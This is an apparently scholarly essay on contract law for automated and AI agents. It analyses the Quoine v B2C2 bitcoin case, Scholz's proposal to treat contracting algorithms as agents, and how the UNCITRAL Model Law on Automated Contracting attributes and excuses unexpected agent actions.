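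This would not have been a general power to undo bad bargains, because Lord Mance relied on the trades being easy to reverse and on nobody having suggested any harm to B2C2 or to an innocent third party. (B2C2 had resold some of the bitcoin, but did not argue that this prevented a reversal.) He gave some weight to Quoine's carelessness, but not enough to justify a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars, and pointed out that a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing. He considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the money once the error was obvious.

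The majority answered that the parties could have bargained for a right to review their trades but had not. A court that later asks whether the price was reasonable gives them the review they had agreed to do without. This is a serious point in a market where a program may resell what it has bought within minutes. Lord Mance's test would also be much harder to apply to a trade at three times the market rate than to one at 250 times.

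The majority's result is easier to defend than its test. The trial judge listed seven errors or omissions that Quoine could have avoided, including the missing alert, the lack of any price limit on forced purchases and the failure to check that customers had the bitcoin they were spending. It seems fair that the loss should fall on the company that could most easily have prevented it. But the majority's test depends on what the programmer knew, which has nothing to do with Quoine's carelessness. An exchange whose cable was damaged through no fault of its own would have lost in the same way.

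### The company that chose the program

Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the company that used the program, so the courts did not have to choose between the programmer's knowledge and the user's. *Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021) agrees with the result but criticises the courts for considering only the programmer. A programmer who writes software for a client is much like a lawyer who drafts a contract, and nobody would determine what the parties intended by asking only the lawyer.

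The problem is worse with off-the-shelf software. Suppose a trading firm chooses a program for its reputation for profiting from other people's errors. The programmer may never have heard of the firm or the exchange, and may have written the relevant feature for a good reason. A court that considered only the programmer's state of mind would overlook the firm's intent to exploit mistakes.

This criticism fits the trial judgment better than the appeal. The trial judge said that the relevant knowledge could not be that of the person who turns the machine on. The Singapore Court of Appeal twice included the knowledge of whoever runs the program, so a firm that learned of the fault at Quoine and kept trading could not rely on its programmer's innocence. The court's position on a firm's reasons for choosing a program is less clear, because the central question is still what someone knew "when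 programming". The natural solution is to treat selecting and configuring a program as part of programming it, since a trader who types 10 into a settings box has made the same decision as Boonen.

Dhanoa also suggests first asking, following the US *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, whether the mistaken party had taken on the risk of the mistake. If the agreement allocates that risk to a party, that party cannot use the defence, whatever the other side knew. The clause making filled orders irreversible would have been strong evidence against Quoine, and a court could perhaps have decided the case without reconstructing Boonen's thoughts.

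### If B2C2's program had learned its prices

Suppose B2C2 had trained a neural network on past trading records to maximise profit, instead of writing a deep price. On a nearly empty exchange, the network quotes a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. Perhaps the records included a few forced purchases at absurd prices, so training favoured very high quotes when other orders were scarce. Nobody chose the price of 10 bitcoin, and reading the code would not explain it.

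Both courts limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge compared B2C2's software to a kitchen blender and left the question of a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own" for later cases. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* (Tan, 2022) addresses that question.

Tan calls a network non-deterministic if it keeps learning after deployment, because its weights change and the same market data may then produce different prices on different days. If the developer freezes the weights before deployment, Tan calls the network deterministic.

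A frozen network is therefore the kind of program that the Court of Appeal was discussing, but the court's reason for looking to the programmer does not apply to it. An investigator could trace the price back to the weights, and the weights back to the training records, without finding anyone who had decided to ask for 10 bitcoin. If Boonen had instead told his original program to pick a deep price at random between 5 and 15, the program would have been non-deterministic, but a court could have asked him why he chose that range just as easily as it asked him about 10. So the majority's method depends on whether somebody chose the output, or at least the limits within which it fell, rather than on whether the program is deterministic.

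Some people's knowledge may still count when the program is a trained network. The majority required knowledge only of a type of mistake, and developers usually test a trading network on past data before using it. If the tests showed that most of its profit came from a few sales at a hundred times the market price, anyone who read the results would have a good idea of how it made money. A firm that used the network for that reason would look very much like someone exploiting other people's mistakes, even if it could not explain any of the network's weights. So would an employee who saw the network quoting 10 bitcoin during an obvious failure and left it running.

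The case is harder if nobody ran a test on an empty exchange and nobody was watching that night, because then no one had actual knowledge. A court might say that a reasonable firm would have run the test, but constructive knowledge alone is not enough in equity. The conduct must also be unconscionable, and Singapore's earlier case law judges that only by the facts the party actually knew. Ignorance would therefore protect the deployer from a finding of actual knowledge and from a finding of unconscionable conduct. Tan expects that mistaken parties will find it hard to prove actual knowledge against the user of an opaque system, and considers whether courts should widen both constructive knowledge and unconscionability so that traders can't use opacity to get around the rule.

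Lord Mance's test would need little adjustment for a program that nobody could read. A court applying it compares the price with the state of the market and considers what a reasonable trader would make of it, so it doesn't matter whether the price came from Boonen or from a network. It would still be unclear how the test applies to less extreme prices, but a company would gain nothing by using such a program.

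The majority's reasoning is also discouraging for a deployer whose own trained agent makes the bad trade. If Pulsar had used a trained network to buy ether and the network had accepted B2C2's price, Pulsar might say it never expected its agent to pay 250 times the market rate. The majority would probably treat this as a mistaken assumption about how the agent worked, not a mistake about a term, so Pulsar would have no defence at common law even if B2C2 had known of the mistake. UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions deals with this situation more directly.

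At trial Quoine had also proposed treating the programs as legal agents of the companies that used them, citing Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts*. The Singapore International Commercial Court declined to rule on the legal relationship between computers and the people who control them, because it could decide the case by considering what Boonen knew. A court may not be able to do the same with a trained network. The law often treats a principal as knowing what their human agent knows, but a court would have to decide what it means for a network to know that a buyer has made a mistake before it could apply that rule to software.

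## Scholz's proposal: treating opaque contracting algorithms as agents of the company that uses them

In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz argues that a deal negotiated by a black-box program is probably unenforceable under existing contract law, and she proposes agency law as the remedy. Nobody had tested the argument against enforceability in court when she wrote, but she called it a "loaded gun" that companies would use when they wanted to get out of a set of contracts.

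### Why a black-box deal may not be a contract

Her main argument is about assent, the agreement that each party has to show:

1. A contract requires each party to show, by words or conduct, that it means to accept particular terms.
2. A company that runs a black-box negotiator shows only that it wants to trade in pursuit of some goal.
3. The program may choose terms that the company could not have anticipated.
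4. Running the program therefore does not show that the company meant to accept those terms.

The shop owner whose trained network ordered 340 units for $19,720 had told it, in effect, to keep her stock costs low. Scholz compares broad instructions like this to an illusory promise, such as "I will buy from you if it suits my business", which commits nobody to anything. According to Scholz, courts have never treated an agreement to pursue a goal only when it is profitable as a contract.

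The case Scholz cites for this, *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), is an odd choice. A fashion designer had given a man the exclusive right to sell her endorsements, then argued that he had promised nothing in return. New York's highest court enforced the agreement because it found that he had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts.

Another, more basic problem with the comparison is that the owner gave the vague instruction to her own program, while the supplier received a definite order for 340 units at $58 each. Scholz says that what the program will do is "unknown to both parties", but that is true only until the program makes an offer. If courts judge intent by how a reasonable supplier would understand the order, the fourth step follows only if the supplier knows that a program placed the order and that the owner had little idea what it would buy.

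Courts often relax the requirements of contract formation for businesses, on the assumption that a sophisticated company knows what it is doing. Scholz thinks this assumption goes too far when the company uses a black-box program, since no company is omniscient. She cites studies showing that companies misunderstand even their own contracting policies. She also rejects the reply that a company accepts the risk of surprises when it chooses to use such a program. She says assumption of risk belongs to tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. A company may have to compensate people its program harms, but that doesn't mean it agreed to the program's contracts.

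Her other argument is about consideration, which is what each party gives or promises in exchange for what it gets. Modern US courts mostly don't ask whether the exchange was fair, only whether the parties bargained for it. Scholz doubts that they did if a program handled the bargaining, especially if both sides used one. Martha Ertman explains the point more clearly in her favourable 2017 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. She says that if the parties don't know what they are promising, one promise can hardly induce the other.

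This is the weaker of the two arguments. A company that leaves its buying to a purchasing manager does none of the bargaining either, but it still pays money to get goods. Scholz concludes only that some black-box deals might not clear what she calls a "very low bar".

### Readable programs and unread forms

Scholz exempts clear-box negotiators whose behaviour is foreseeable and limited in scope, because a company that knows roughly what its program might agree to and still uses it shows that it is willing to accept any of those results. A program that is easy to read does not qualify if its results are unlimited. Bordeebook's rule was one line long, but it placed no limit on the price the seller might ask.

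Scholz comes close to accepting that a black-box program with written limits belongs in the same group. She writes that a program acting within the parameters its user planned for is a "conduit" for the user's intent. She considers deals doubtful when they go beyond what the company reasonably anticipated, or when they result from an instruction too broad to show any particular intent. Her argument is narrower than the claim that black-box contracts are unenforceable, and it depends less on whether anyone can read the program.

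One objection is that a company could consent to its program's contracts in the way people consent to standard forms they haven't read. Scholz discusses the contract theorist Randy Barnett's view that someone who signs such a form consents to be legally bound, not to each clause. Not reading the form can be rational, and Barnett excludes only terms beyond some bound of reasonableness.

Scholz answers that a form already exists when the customer signs it, so a customer who hasn't read it is ignorant of something definite. When a company starts a black-box program, there is "no fixed set of things" that it has failed to read.

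The difference is real, because a worried customer can read the form but the shop owner cannot read next month's orders. However, an owner who uses a simple written rule can't read them either, since they don't exist yet. Barnett's limit would also transfer quite easily. A company could consent to whatever contracts its program makes, except those that no reasonable company would have expected.

### Four policy concerns

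Scholz also gives four reasons for courts not to enforce black-box contracts automatically.

One, which she calls the valuation principle, is that contracts reveal what people want in more detail than prices do. Someone who buys a house for the market price may have chosen it because it is brick or because there is good hiking nearby. If a program chooses the deal, the contract no longer shows what anyone consciously preferred. This argument is more persuasive for houses than for the securities trades Scholz mostly discusses, where traders usually want little except a profit.

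Scholz is also concerned about uncertainty, because companies often act on patterns they found in data by what she calls "guess and check", without knowing why the patterns hold. A company can manage that risk in its own business, but when many such programs trade with each other, nobody manages the combined risk. She gives flash crashes as an example and argues that the law should assign responsibility at the point where companies deal with each other. Trading between readable programs can create the same problem, as the two booksellers showed.

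Her remaining concerns are responsibility and social welfare. Programs increasingly do work that calls for financial or moral judgment, and she thinks the law must make clear who is responsible for it. She also worries that powerful companies could use such programs to charge each customer the most that customer will pay, or to preserve existing social hierarchies behind a process that looks neutral.

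These concerns can conflict. If nobody chose a contract, the valuation principle is a reason not to enforce it, but refusing to enforce it lets the company that ran the program escape responsibility. The danger to social welfare is greatest for consumers, and in her 2018 article on consumer contracts, Scholz limited her approach to deals between businesses. She argued that companies tend to use forms that suit regular participants in their industry, while consumers have little knowledge of the terms and no control over them. A consumer dealing with a program that has data on her weaknesses might be able to escape the contract on the ground of undue influence, an existing defence for people whose will someone else has overcome.

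### The algorithm as a constructive agent

Scholz proposes that courts treat a contracting algorithm as a "constructive agent" of the company that uses it, which means the law would treat it as if it were an agent without treating it as a person. She notes that writers have also compared algorithms to dangerous animals, children and slaves. She prefers agency because the law already attributes a human agent's knowledge and intent to a principal who was not there.

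The company could authorise the program in advance or ratify its contracts afterwards. Scholz expects ratification to be more common, because a company can't specify beforehand every decision that it wants such a program to make. Ratification requires objective evidence that the company knew what the program had done and chose to be bound by it. She suggests three ways to provide evidence of intent:

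- The company could run a second program, which she calls a "stalking algorithm", to report on the first in real time and suggest why it is acting as it is.
- It could buy insurance against the program's unpredictable behaviour.
- It could have a person approve each transaction.

Courts would enforce contracts that had this support and give relief from those that did not. Companies want enforceable contracts, so they would have a reason to keep track of their programs. A company that had shown enough intent to make a contract would also find it harder to deny intent if a regulator accused it of market manipulation.

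If the shop owner looks at the order for 340 units and approves it, she has clearly accepted those particular terms. Ordinary contract law already covers that case, so there is no need to call the program her agent.

Monitoring is less conclusive evidence of the company's intent. A report on a trade that took milliseconds arrives after the trade, and it is evidence of intent only if somebody reads it and could have objected. If the company reads a month of reports and leaves the program running, that is good evidence that it accepts trades like those it has seen, but weaker evidence that it accepts a trade unlike any of them.

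Insurance is the strangest of the three. A homeowner who insures against fire has not agreed to a fire. A company's insurance policy shows that it expected surprises and arranged to pay for them. That means it accepted a risk, which Scholz had said is not the same as assenting to a contract.

By 2018 Scholz seems to have changed her mind about this. In the consumer article, she describes arguments from assumption of risk as "highly persuasive" for deals between businesses, and writes of making businesses "strictly liable" for what an algorithm does in forming a contract. Strict liability means that a company is liable even if it was not at fault. A company that had neither monitored its program nor ratified the deal would then still be bound, so the relief she offered in 2017 largely disappears.

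The 2017 article already partly supported the stricter rule. Scholz cites a 1975 US case in which an assistant manager's contract bound a company even though he had neither actual nor apparent authority to make it. The court reasoned that the company was best placed to control its own assistant managers. A company is likewise better placed than a stranger to control its program, whether or not it can explain the program's choices. In *Algorithms and Contract Law*, Scholz (2019) again called for courts to rely openly on constructive agency, arguing that confusion about the technology had made court decisions inconsistent.

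### Applying the proposal to The DAO

Scholz argues that if The DAO's program was the investors' agent, the investors should not be able to recover their money from the attacker, and the attacker could have sued for breach of contract if the money had not arrived. She admits this is "rather harsh", but thinks it would make the creators of such funds and their investors more careful.

This result is hard to derive from her own remedy. Nobody approved the attacker's withdrawals, and the investors who collected refunds after the hard fork rejected them rather than ratifying them. If the investors were bound, it must have been because they authorised the program in advance by buying tokens under terms that gave the code priority. But that showed only a general willingness to accept whatever the code did. Earlier in the article, Scholz uses the same investors as a "great example" of people who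 had not assented to particular contracts, and quotes a *New York Times* comparison of the fund to "a bakery with no baker".

Ordinary agency law might well have favoured the investors, because under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), apparent authority protects only third parties who reasonably believe the agent has authority. The attacker could point to the website's terms, but could hardly claim to believe that the other investors wanted anyone to withdraw the same share repeatedly. The attacker also held tokens and so was one of the principals on Scholz's account, which makes the dispute look more like one between members of a fund than one over a contract with an outsider.

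Her proposal would also have given the incentive she hopes to create to the wrong people. Slock.it wrote the faulty code, but the investors would have borne the loss, and they could not correct the code without the agreement of thousands of others.

### Ratifying a deal that nobody can explain

A company has to know what it is ratifying, but it can understand the terms of a deal even if the program that made the deal is a black box. The shop owner can see that the network ordered 340 units at $58, and she can see the supplier and delivery date. She doesn't know why the network placed the order, but people who employ human buyers often don't know their reasons either. If she understands the terms and sells the goods, she has ratified the order.

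The volume of deals is a bigger obstacle than the opacity of the algorithm. The contract scholar David Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?* (2026), describes a company whose purchasing agent makes 12,000 deals with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause that would make the company cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. A principal who knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorised deal ratifies all of it, including terms she never saw, and Hoffman thinks the company's defence that it did not know would be open to challenge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. The same thing could have happened with a clear-box agent, since the cause was an incorrect setting.

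Ratification could also give the company an unfair choice. Suppose the owner learns of the order on Tuesday afternoon and waits. She can ratify the order at a profit if the market price rises to $75, or say she never agreed to it if the price falls to $40. Agency law limits this tactic by letting the other side withdraw before the principal ratifies, but a supplier who thinks it already has a contract has no reason to withdraw.

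Ertman, in her Jotwell review, praised the proposal partly because it would stop companies from treating their programs' agreements as binding only when convenient. It would do so if courts find that the company authorised the program in advance, or hold the company strictly liable. If enforcement depends mainly on ratification, the proposal could produce the behaviour Ertman wanted to prevent. Hoffman raises a similar concern that if the excuse "my agent did it, not me" worked, companies would use agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents did.

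A company could avoid all this by approving every trade, but it would lose most of the benefit of automation, and all of it in high-speed trading. In *Contracting By Agent*, the lawyer Neal Patel (2026) suggests a compromise in which companies set explicit limits on an agent's discretion and require confirmation only at high-risk points. The shop owner might require her own approval only for orders above $5,000. The order for $19,720 would then have waited for her. Smaller orders would still depend on her consent in advance, because she would not see them before they became contracts.

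### Can software be an agent in law?

An apparently simple objection to Scholz's proposal is that software cannot be an agent under agency law because it is not a person and cannot consent. Dalton Powell, writing about legal personhood for AI, notes that the *Restatement* currently classifies computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them.

Deborah DeMott, who as Reporter was responsible for drafting the *Restatement*, explains the reasoning in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006). She compares a contracting program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as if any other tool had malfunctioned. The user can't compare the program to an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own, for which the employer may not be liable.

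Agency can therefore be the more lenient approach. Scholz presents it as a way to hold companies accountable, because she thinks the "mere tool" view ignores how little companies may know about their programs. But unlike a tool, an agent can exceed its authority, and a principal may escape a contract that the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to make. If the shop owner had privately capped orders at 100 units and the network had ignored the cap, agency law would give her an argument that DeMott's approach would not.

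Scholz uses the word "constructive" so that she doesn't have to claim that algorithms meet the *Restatement*'s definition. This lets her borrow the rules while accepting that programs are not persons. But many of the rules depend on the agent having a mind. The American Law Institute defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, and a neural network has no such beliefs in any sense that a court could easily examine. A court could instead consider what a sensible human buyer with the same instructions would have believed. That might work, but the court would really be interpreting the owner's instructions, with little reference to the network.

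DeMott returned to the subject in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, which Eliza Mik reviews in Jotwell's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (October 2026). DeMott still regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agents must also answer for losses they cause, so they need assets of their own, which software lacks. She warns that people who borrow selectively from agency law may use its terms without the rules that give them meaning.

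One of those rules treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows. DeMott accepts that applying it to software could simplify litigation. But it might also mean that a company is treated as knowing everything its AI agent has processed or could have inferred. Mik points out that the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and that it would be difficult to extract anything comparable from a network's weights.

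DeMott would still let courts use apparent authority when a company presents a tool to outsiders as able to act for it. Mik doubts that this is necessary, because if the software is a tool, its user is already responsible. She adds that customers who deal with a company's shopping bot may not think of the bot and the company as two parties, in which case they have no belief about the bot's authority. Her first objection seems right for most contract disputes. The two approaches would differ mainly when the counterparty had reason to suspect that the company did not want the deal. Agency law would then deny apparent authority, while a court that treated the software only as a tool would have to turn to the law of mistake, with the difficulties that arose in Quoine.

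*AI agent agency* raises the more practical worry that consumers who hear software called their agent may assume it owes them the loyalty a human agent would.

### Chopra and White's version

Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggested using agency law before Scholz did. In a 2009 article that Scholz cites, they set out six possible solutions to what they called the contracting problem. Four required little or no change to existing law. The fifth was to treat programs as legal agents but not legal persons, and the sixth was to treat them as both.

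The fifth solution is close to Scholz's but relies more on authority. The company sets the limits of the program's authority and is generally bound only by contracts within them. The parties don't have to wait to see whether the company will ratify a contract. The approach suits a trained network with written limits, because a court can check whether an order was within those limits without understanding the network. If the limits are private, the supplier still needs the protection of the apparent authority doctrine.

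Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, later went further and argued for legal personhood. There is precedent for this, since lawmakers made companies legal persons because it was useful. Scholz deliberately avoids arguing for personhood. It would meet the *Restatement*'s formal requirement, but a program would still have no money to pay for its mistakes unless somebody provided the funds.

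Later writers have mostly been sceptical of the agency approach. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law. Kolt quotes Anthony Bellia's view that the relationship would be "unrecognizable" as one between principal and agent, and Shawn Bayern's that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected actions by algorithms. Kolt suggests that agency might be a matter of degree, with the case for applying agency law growing stronger as software becomes more autonomous. This fits Scholz's distinction between tools and agents. However, greater autonomy does not make a program more able to consent or pay damages.

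In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl more modestly propose using agency law as a guide for developers rather than applying it directly to software. Developers could treat it as a list of harms to avoid, such as agents that exceed their authority or serve somebody else's interests. This is sensible advice, but it does not settle who pays for the 340 units.

### Consent to a range of deals

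The ordinary law of agreements may be a better place to start than agency law. *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency* (2020) defends this alternative, arguing that most of agency law "translates very poorly" to algorithms, which lack intent and reasonable understanding. Instead, an algorithm can cause an event, and people's agreements can give that event legal effect. A shop and its supplier might agree, for example, that any order from the shop's account for up to 500 units will be binding. The order for 340 units would then bind the shop, and nobody would need to decide whether the network was an agent or what it intended.

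Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, reaches a similar position from a more radical starting point. He argues that the law has no reason to enforce language-model output that is entirely disconnected from anyone's subjective intent. He treats the objective theory of contract as a rule about evidence, under which courts look at what people said and did because they can't trust people's later accounts of what they meant. As Hoffman explains, Toomey would still enforce an agreement between two people to be bound by whatever a model produces, because the people did agree to something.

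Hoffman accepts much of this theory but thinks it misses the disputes most likely to reach courts. In those disputes, companies send agents to deal with strangers, with no earlier agreement between the two sides, and "the principals authorized the agent but not the transaction". This is almost exactly the situation that worried Scholz. Hoffman still sees good reasons to enforce such deals. The supplier may already have shipped the goods, and it would be expensive for courts to investigate what each company agreed to every time an agent made a purchase.

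In many of these cases, a user's consent to a range of deals can bind her without the fiction that the algorithm is her agent. The shop owner chose to connect the network to an account that suppliers would recognise as hers, and she chose whether to limit it. She therefore consented to any orders her instructions and limits allowed, even though she didn't know which ones would follow. The insurers in the English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on in *Quoine* were bound in much the same way.

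Patel argues that the more discretion an agent has, the harder it becomes to say that its user assented to the exact deal. In one of his examples, a household shopping agent buys a replacement product that works just as well, but the seller's terms turn the purchase into a subscription. The user wanted the product and authorised a substitute, but it is doubtful that she agreed to pay every month. Patel thinks she would also have a stronger argument than an ordinary online shopper that the terms were unfair, because she never visited the page where they appeared.

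A court could compare the shop's order of 340 units at $58 with what the owner had allowed and what the supplier had reason to believe. If she set no limit and the supplier often received orders of that size, she should probably have to pay, even though no one could have explained the network's choice. If the supplier knew that she had never bought more than 100 units and had nowhere to store 340, her case would be much stronger, and it would be just as strong if the order had come from a one-line rule.

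## The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting: when an unexpected action still binds

Legislators as well as judges can decide when an agent's unexpected order binds the company that used the agent. UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a text for legislators to work from. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider it when writing or revising laws on electronic commerce. A model law, which is not a treaty, takes effect in a country only when the legislature enacts it, with any changes it wants.

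Kern writes in *From Code to Consent* that companies using AI in international supply chains need the offers and acceptances their software sends to be valid in every country involved, but national laws deal with this differently. The Model Law is a modest response, and UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that it is not a complete code. The drafters assumed that existing contract law could handle automated deals, and tried to remove obstacles to applying it.

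### One set of rules for readable and unreadable programs

The Model Law applies the same rules to clear-box and black-box agents. Its definition of an automated system in Article 1 includes both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, so it covers the shop's written rule, its trained network and a shopping agent built on a language model. A supervised system also meets the definition if it could act without supervision.

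UNCITRAL wanted the text to suit future technologies, so it left out the term "artificial intelligence". However, the guide explains that AI systems are less predictable than other programs because they can perform actions to achieve a predefined objective, not just predefined actions.

The drafters also avoided calling systems "autonomous", because the word might imply that a system has a will of its own. For the same reason, they wrote about a system's "actions" rather than its "decisions". In their view, the person using the system makes the decisions, and the system only produces the outcome. If a statute described a pricing agent as making decisions, a seller could more easily argue that a bad price was the agent's decision and not the seller's.

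UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) described automation as creating something of a "disconnect" between the parties and their contractual actions, and said this disconnect grows as systems become more complex. The final guide omits that passage but keeps the underlying concern that people may be unable to explain an AI system's action or trace it to any party's will.

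Under Article 5, nobody can challenge the validity of a contract on the sole ground that no person reviewed what the system did. That removes the simplest objection to automated deals, but it leaves other grounds open, so a court could still accept Scholz's argument about assent. Article 6 gives similar protection to contracts written in computer code. It would have helped to show that The DAO's code could be a contract, but it would not have helped decide whether that contract allowed the attacker's withdrawals, because the drafters left interpretation to other law.

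### Whose action it is

Article 7 attributes each action to a person. The parties can agree on how to do this, either in a contract between them or by accepting a trading platform's rules. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

UNCITRAL means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. A court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, as well as the type of contract and usual trade practice. It doesn't have to establish what that person was thinking or that they knew what the system was doing. The order for 340 units would therefore be the shop owner's, even though she can't explain it.

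UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that companies ran their own systems or had someone run them on their behalf. The drafters of Article 7 also had in mind systems that a third party operates and the contracting parties barely control. If a manufacturer uses an online marketplace's agent to quote prices to buyers there, the quotes are the manufacturer's. The manufacturer may have a claim against the marketplace for supplying a bad agent, but the Model Law does not deal with that claim.

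A user can't deny attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". Other rules, such as the law of mistake, determine whether surprise changes the legal consequences.

The words "for that purpose" might still give a user an argument against being bound. Suppose the manufacturer sets up an agent only to quote prices, and the agent orders two tonnes of steel. The manufacturer could argue that it never used the agent for buying, which is different from arguing that the order was unexpected. This argument would probably fail under UNCITRAL's approach, because the manufacturer still has a stronger link to the order than anyone else. But a court that read the words more literally could reach a different result.

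The drafters considered adding a rule for determining a party's state of mind. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, which resembles the programmer-knowledge test in *Quoine*. They dropped the idea because national laws vary so much in their requirements for intent and knowledge, and left the matter to judges.

### Article 8 and the $40 pump

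UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a company bears the risk of what its automated system produces. Article 8 makes a limited exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party cannot rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

- The party behind the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew that it was unexpected, or ought to have known.

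UNCITRAL put the article in square brackets, with a footnote offering it to states that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. During the drafting, some people thought existing law was enough and that a new rule might interfere with basic concepts of national contract law. Others thought a new rule could fill gaps. The article conflicts with UNCITRAL's usual aim of applying the same law to a deal however the parties make it, because the article doesn't help a company whose human clerk quotes the wrong price.

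Article 8 also covers deterministic programs, although the drafters were mainly concerned with non-deterministic AI. It applies whether the system worked as designed or the unexpected action resulted from a programming error, a transmission error or interference by an outsider. This is useful to the deployer of a black-box agent, who may never find out which of these happened.

Suppose a manufacturer uses a trained agent to quote prices to business customers for a pump that normally sells for $4,000. The agent quotes $40, and a customer orders ten pumps at that price. The two companies have no earlier agreement about automated systems, and their country has enacted the Model Law, including Article 8. Article 7 attributes the quote to the manufacturer.

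#### A human buyer who notices

If the customer's purchasing manager realises that the price must be wrong and hurries to accept it, the manufacturer has a strong case under Article 8, because she actually knew that the manufacturer did not expect the quote. If she claimed to have taken it for a clearance sale, a court could still ask what a reasonable buyer would have known, so she would need some sign that there was a sale.

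A court must also be satisfied that the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the quote. UNCITRAL says the court should consider the circumstances when the agent made the quote, including the nature of the contract and the practices of the trade. Information about the agent's design may be relevant, but it is not necessarily decisive, because the user might not understand it. During the drafting, an unexpected action was described as one that would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms if it had known in advance. A price of $40 easily fits that description.

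Article 8 refers to "the action", so the better reading is that the manufacturer must have been able to expect a quote like this one. If the agent had quoted $35 and $50 for the same pump in testing, the manufacturer could have expected this quote. The customer might argue that any reasonable manufacturer expects strange mistakes because everyone knows AI agents make them. But if that were enough, Article 8 would never help the users of unpredictable systems, who were the main reason for writing it.

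This condition can favour users of black-box agents. Suppose the manufacturer had instead used a one-line rule that undercut the cheapest similar listing by 1%, and the rule matched the pump with a $40.40 spare seal. A court might find that a careful seller would have foreseen this and set a minimum price. It would be harder to show that a careful seller could have foreseen the same quote from a neural network. A court could reduce this advantage by considering which tests and limits a reasonable user of a network would have thought necessary.

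Because both conditions must hold, a manufacturer that should have foreseen the quote loses its protection under Article 8 even against a buyer who knew about the error. However, the article preserves the ordinary law of mistake, under which the purchasing manager's knowledge would still give the manufacturer a defence in many countries.

Even if the manufacturer wins, the customer doesn't have to pay $4,000 for each pump. Article 8 stops the customer from relying on the $40 quote, which can mean there is no contract. Other law would deal with any money already paid.

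#### A buyer's agent with nobody watching

Suppose the customer's own agent was instructed to buy ten suitable pumps as cheaply as possible, and accepted the quote within a second. The acceptance is the customer's action under Article 7, but nobody at the customer's company knew of the quote. The outcome depends on whether the customer ought to have known that the manufacturer didn't expect the quote.

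UNCITRAL explains this test as what a reasonable person "in the same situation as the party" would have known, but it doesn't say whether that situation includes the absence of any human buyer. If it includes that absence, a reasonable person would not have seen the quote, and the customer gets $40,000 worth of pumps for $400. If a court imagines a reasonable person reading the quote, the customer is in the same position as the purchasing manager.

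Imagining a person who reads the quote is more consistent with the Model Law. Under Article 3, courts fill gaps according to the text's general principles, and one of these is that the law should not treat a deal differently solely because a party used an automated system. A customer who would lose the dispute if a human buyer had handled the purchase should therefore not win it because an automated system did. Article 10, under which a party that breaks a legal rule generally cannot escape the consequences just because it used an automated system, also offers some support. That support is only indirect because Article 8 doesn't impose a duty that the customer could break.

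On this reading, a court would compare the quote with the market, much as Lord Mance proposed in *Quoine*, and would not need to ask what either company's programmer had in mind. Article 8 would also be more generous to the manufacturer than the Singapore law applied in that case, because the manufacturer would not have to show a mistake about a term of the contract or unconscionable conduct by the customer.

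Article 8 does not specify when the customer must have the relevant knowledge. The customer's staff may see the price the next morning, before the pumps arrive. If knowledge at that point were enough, the manufacturer could always defeat the order by sending an email saying it had not expected the quote. The condition would then protect nobody, so a court should probably consider what the customer knew, or ought to have known, when its agent accepted.

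A language-model agent might also record in its log that the price looked wrong. A court could treat the log as evidence of what a reasonable person with the same information would have noticed, without having to decide whether software can know things.

#### A quote that is 15% too low

If the agent quotes $3,400, the manufacturer almost certainly cannot rely on Article 8. The 15% reduction looks to the customer like an ordinary discount, and it would be difficult to call it fundamentally different terms. A manufacturer that lets an agent set prices can also reasonably expect some quotes of this size.

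The loss could still be large. If each pump costs $3,600 to make, the manufacturer loses $200 on every sale, or $100,000 if the agent sells 500 before anybody notices. No customer had reason to suspect an error. The manufacturer has to bear the loss however opaque its agent is. This seems fair, because only the manufacturer could have set a minimum price or checked the day's sales.

### The US act and the defence it left out

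US states have had a statute on automated contracts for much longer. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for states to adopt, issued the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in the summer of 1999. *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (Gabriel, 2000) compares it with UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce from the perspective of a member of the drafting committee. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* includes it among existing laws that apply to AI shopping agents.

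Under section 14, programs that the act calls "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The official comments treat such a program as its user's tool, a view that Scholz criticises. According to the comments, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine", for example when a system reorders stock that is running low. This makes sense for the shop's written rule, in which anyone can find the owner's intention to buy 100 units, but it is less convincing for the trained network, whose weights do not record an intention to buy 340.

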